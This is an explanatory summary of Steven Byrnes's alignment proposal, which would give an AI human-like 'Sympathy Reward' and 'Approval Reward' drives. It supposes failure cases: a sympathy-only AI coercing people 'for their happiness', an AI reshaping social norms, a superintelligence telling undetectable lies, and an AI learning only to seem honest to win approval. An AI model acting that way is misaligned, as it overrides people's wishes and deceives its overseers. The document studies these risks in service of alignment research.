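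Byrnes picks two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want others to like them, and it grows into pride in being a certain sort of person, which can influence them even when nobody is watching. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy seeing enemies suffer and want to pick fights with them.

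An AI motivated only by sympathy would be another maverick nanny, which might strap people to tables and give them heroin to make them happy. Approval Reward would counteract this, because an AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes would be reluctant to treat anyone this way if they objected. The plan therefore needs motives that conflict. Byrnes infers that there should be some strength between too weak to have any effect and too strong for other motives to matter, at which sympathy influences the AI without taking over, though he doesn't know what it is. Even if he is right, the AI might still behave badly when both drives influence it.

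Byrnes worries about several ways the plan could fail. The AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or not extend it to people. It might gradually change social norms until they permitted what its sympathy recommended. Human decency may also depend on a rough balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he says, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could ever discover. He eventually concludes that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires that pride in the right way.

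An AI might learn to be proud of whatever the people it admires approve of. Byrnes fears it would then learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns approval. He prefers to start from a desire of the AI's own. If it disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to admire people who seek the truth and share it, and then take pride in being like them. He admits he is describing his own temperament. He presents this as an idea that might work, but wonders whether such a convoluted arrangement would stay stable once the AI had new powers and could modify itself.

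If it did work, people would have a better chance of predicting the AI by imagining themselves in its place, because more of its machinery would be like theirs. But the programmers would first have to connect the reward to the AI's concepts of human feelings, so that it received sympathy reward for thinking that a person is happy and not for something that merely correlates with happiness. One method Byrnes is considering is to let the AI learn from watching people, then look inside it for those concepts and label them. People would still have to read part of an opaque network, but they would at least know what to look for.
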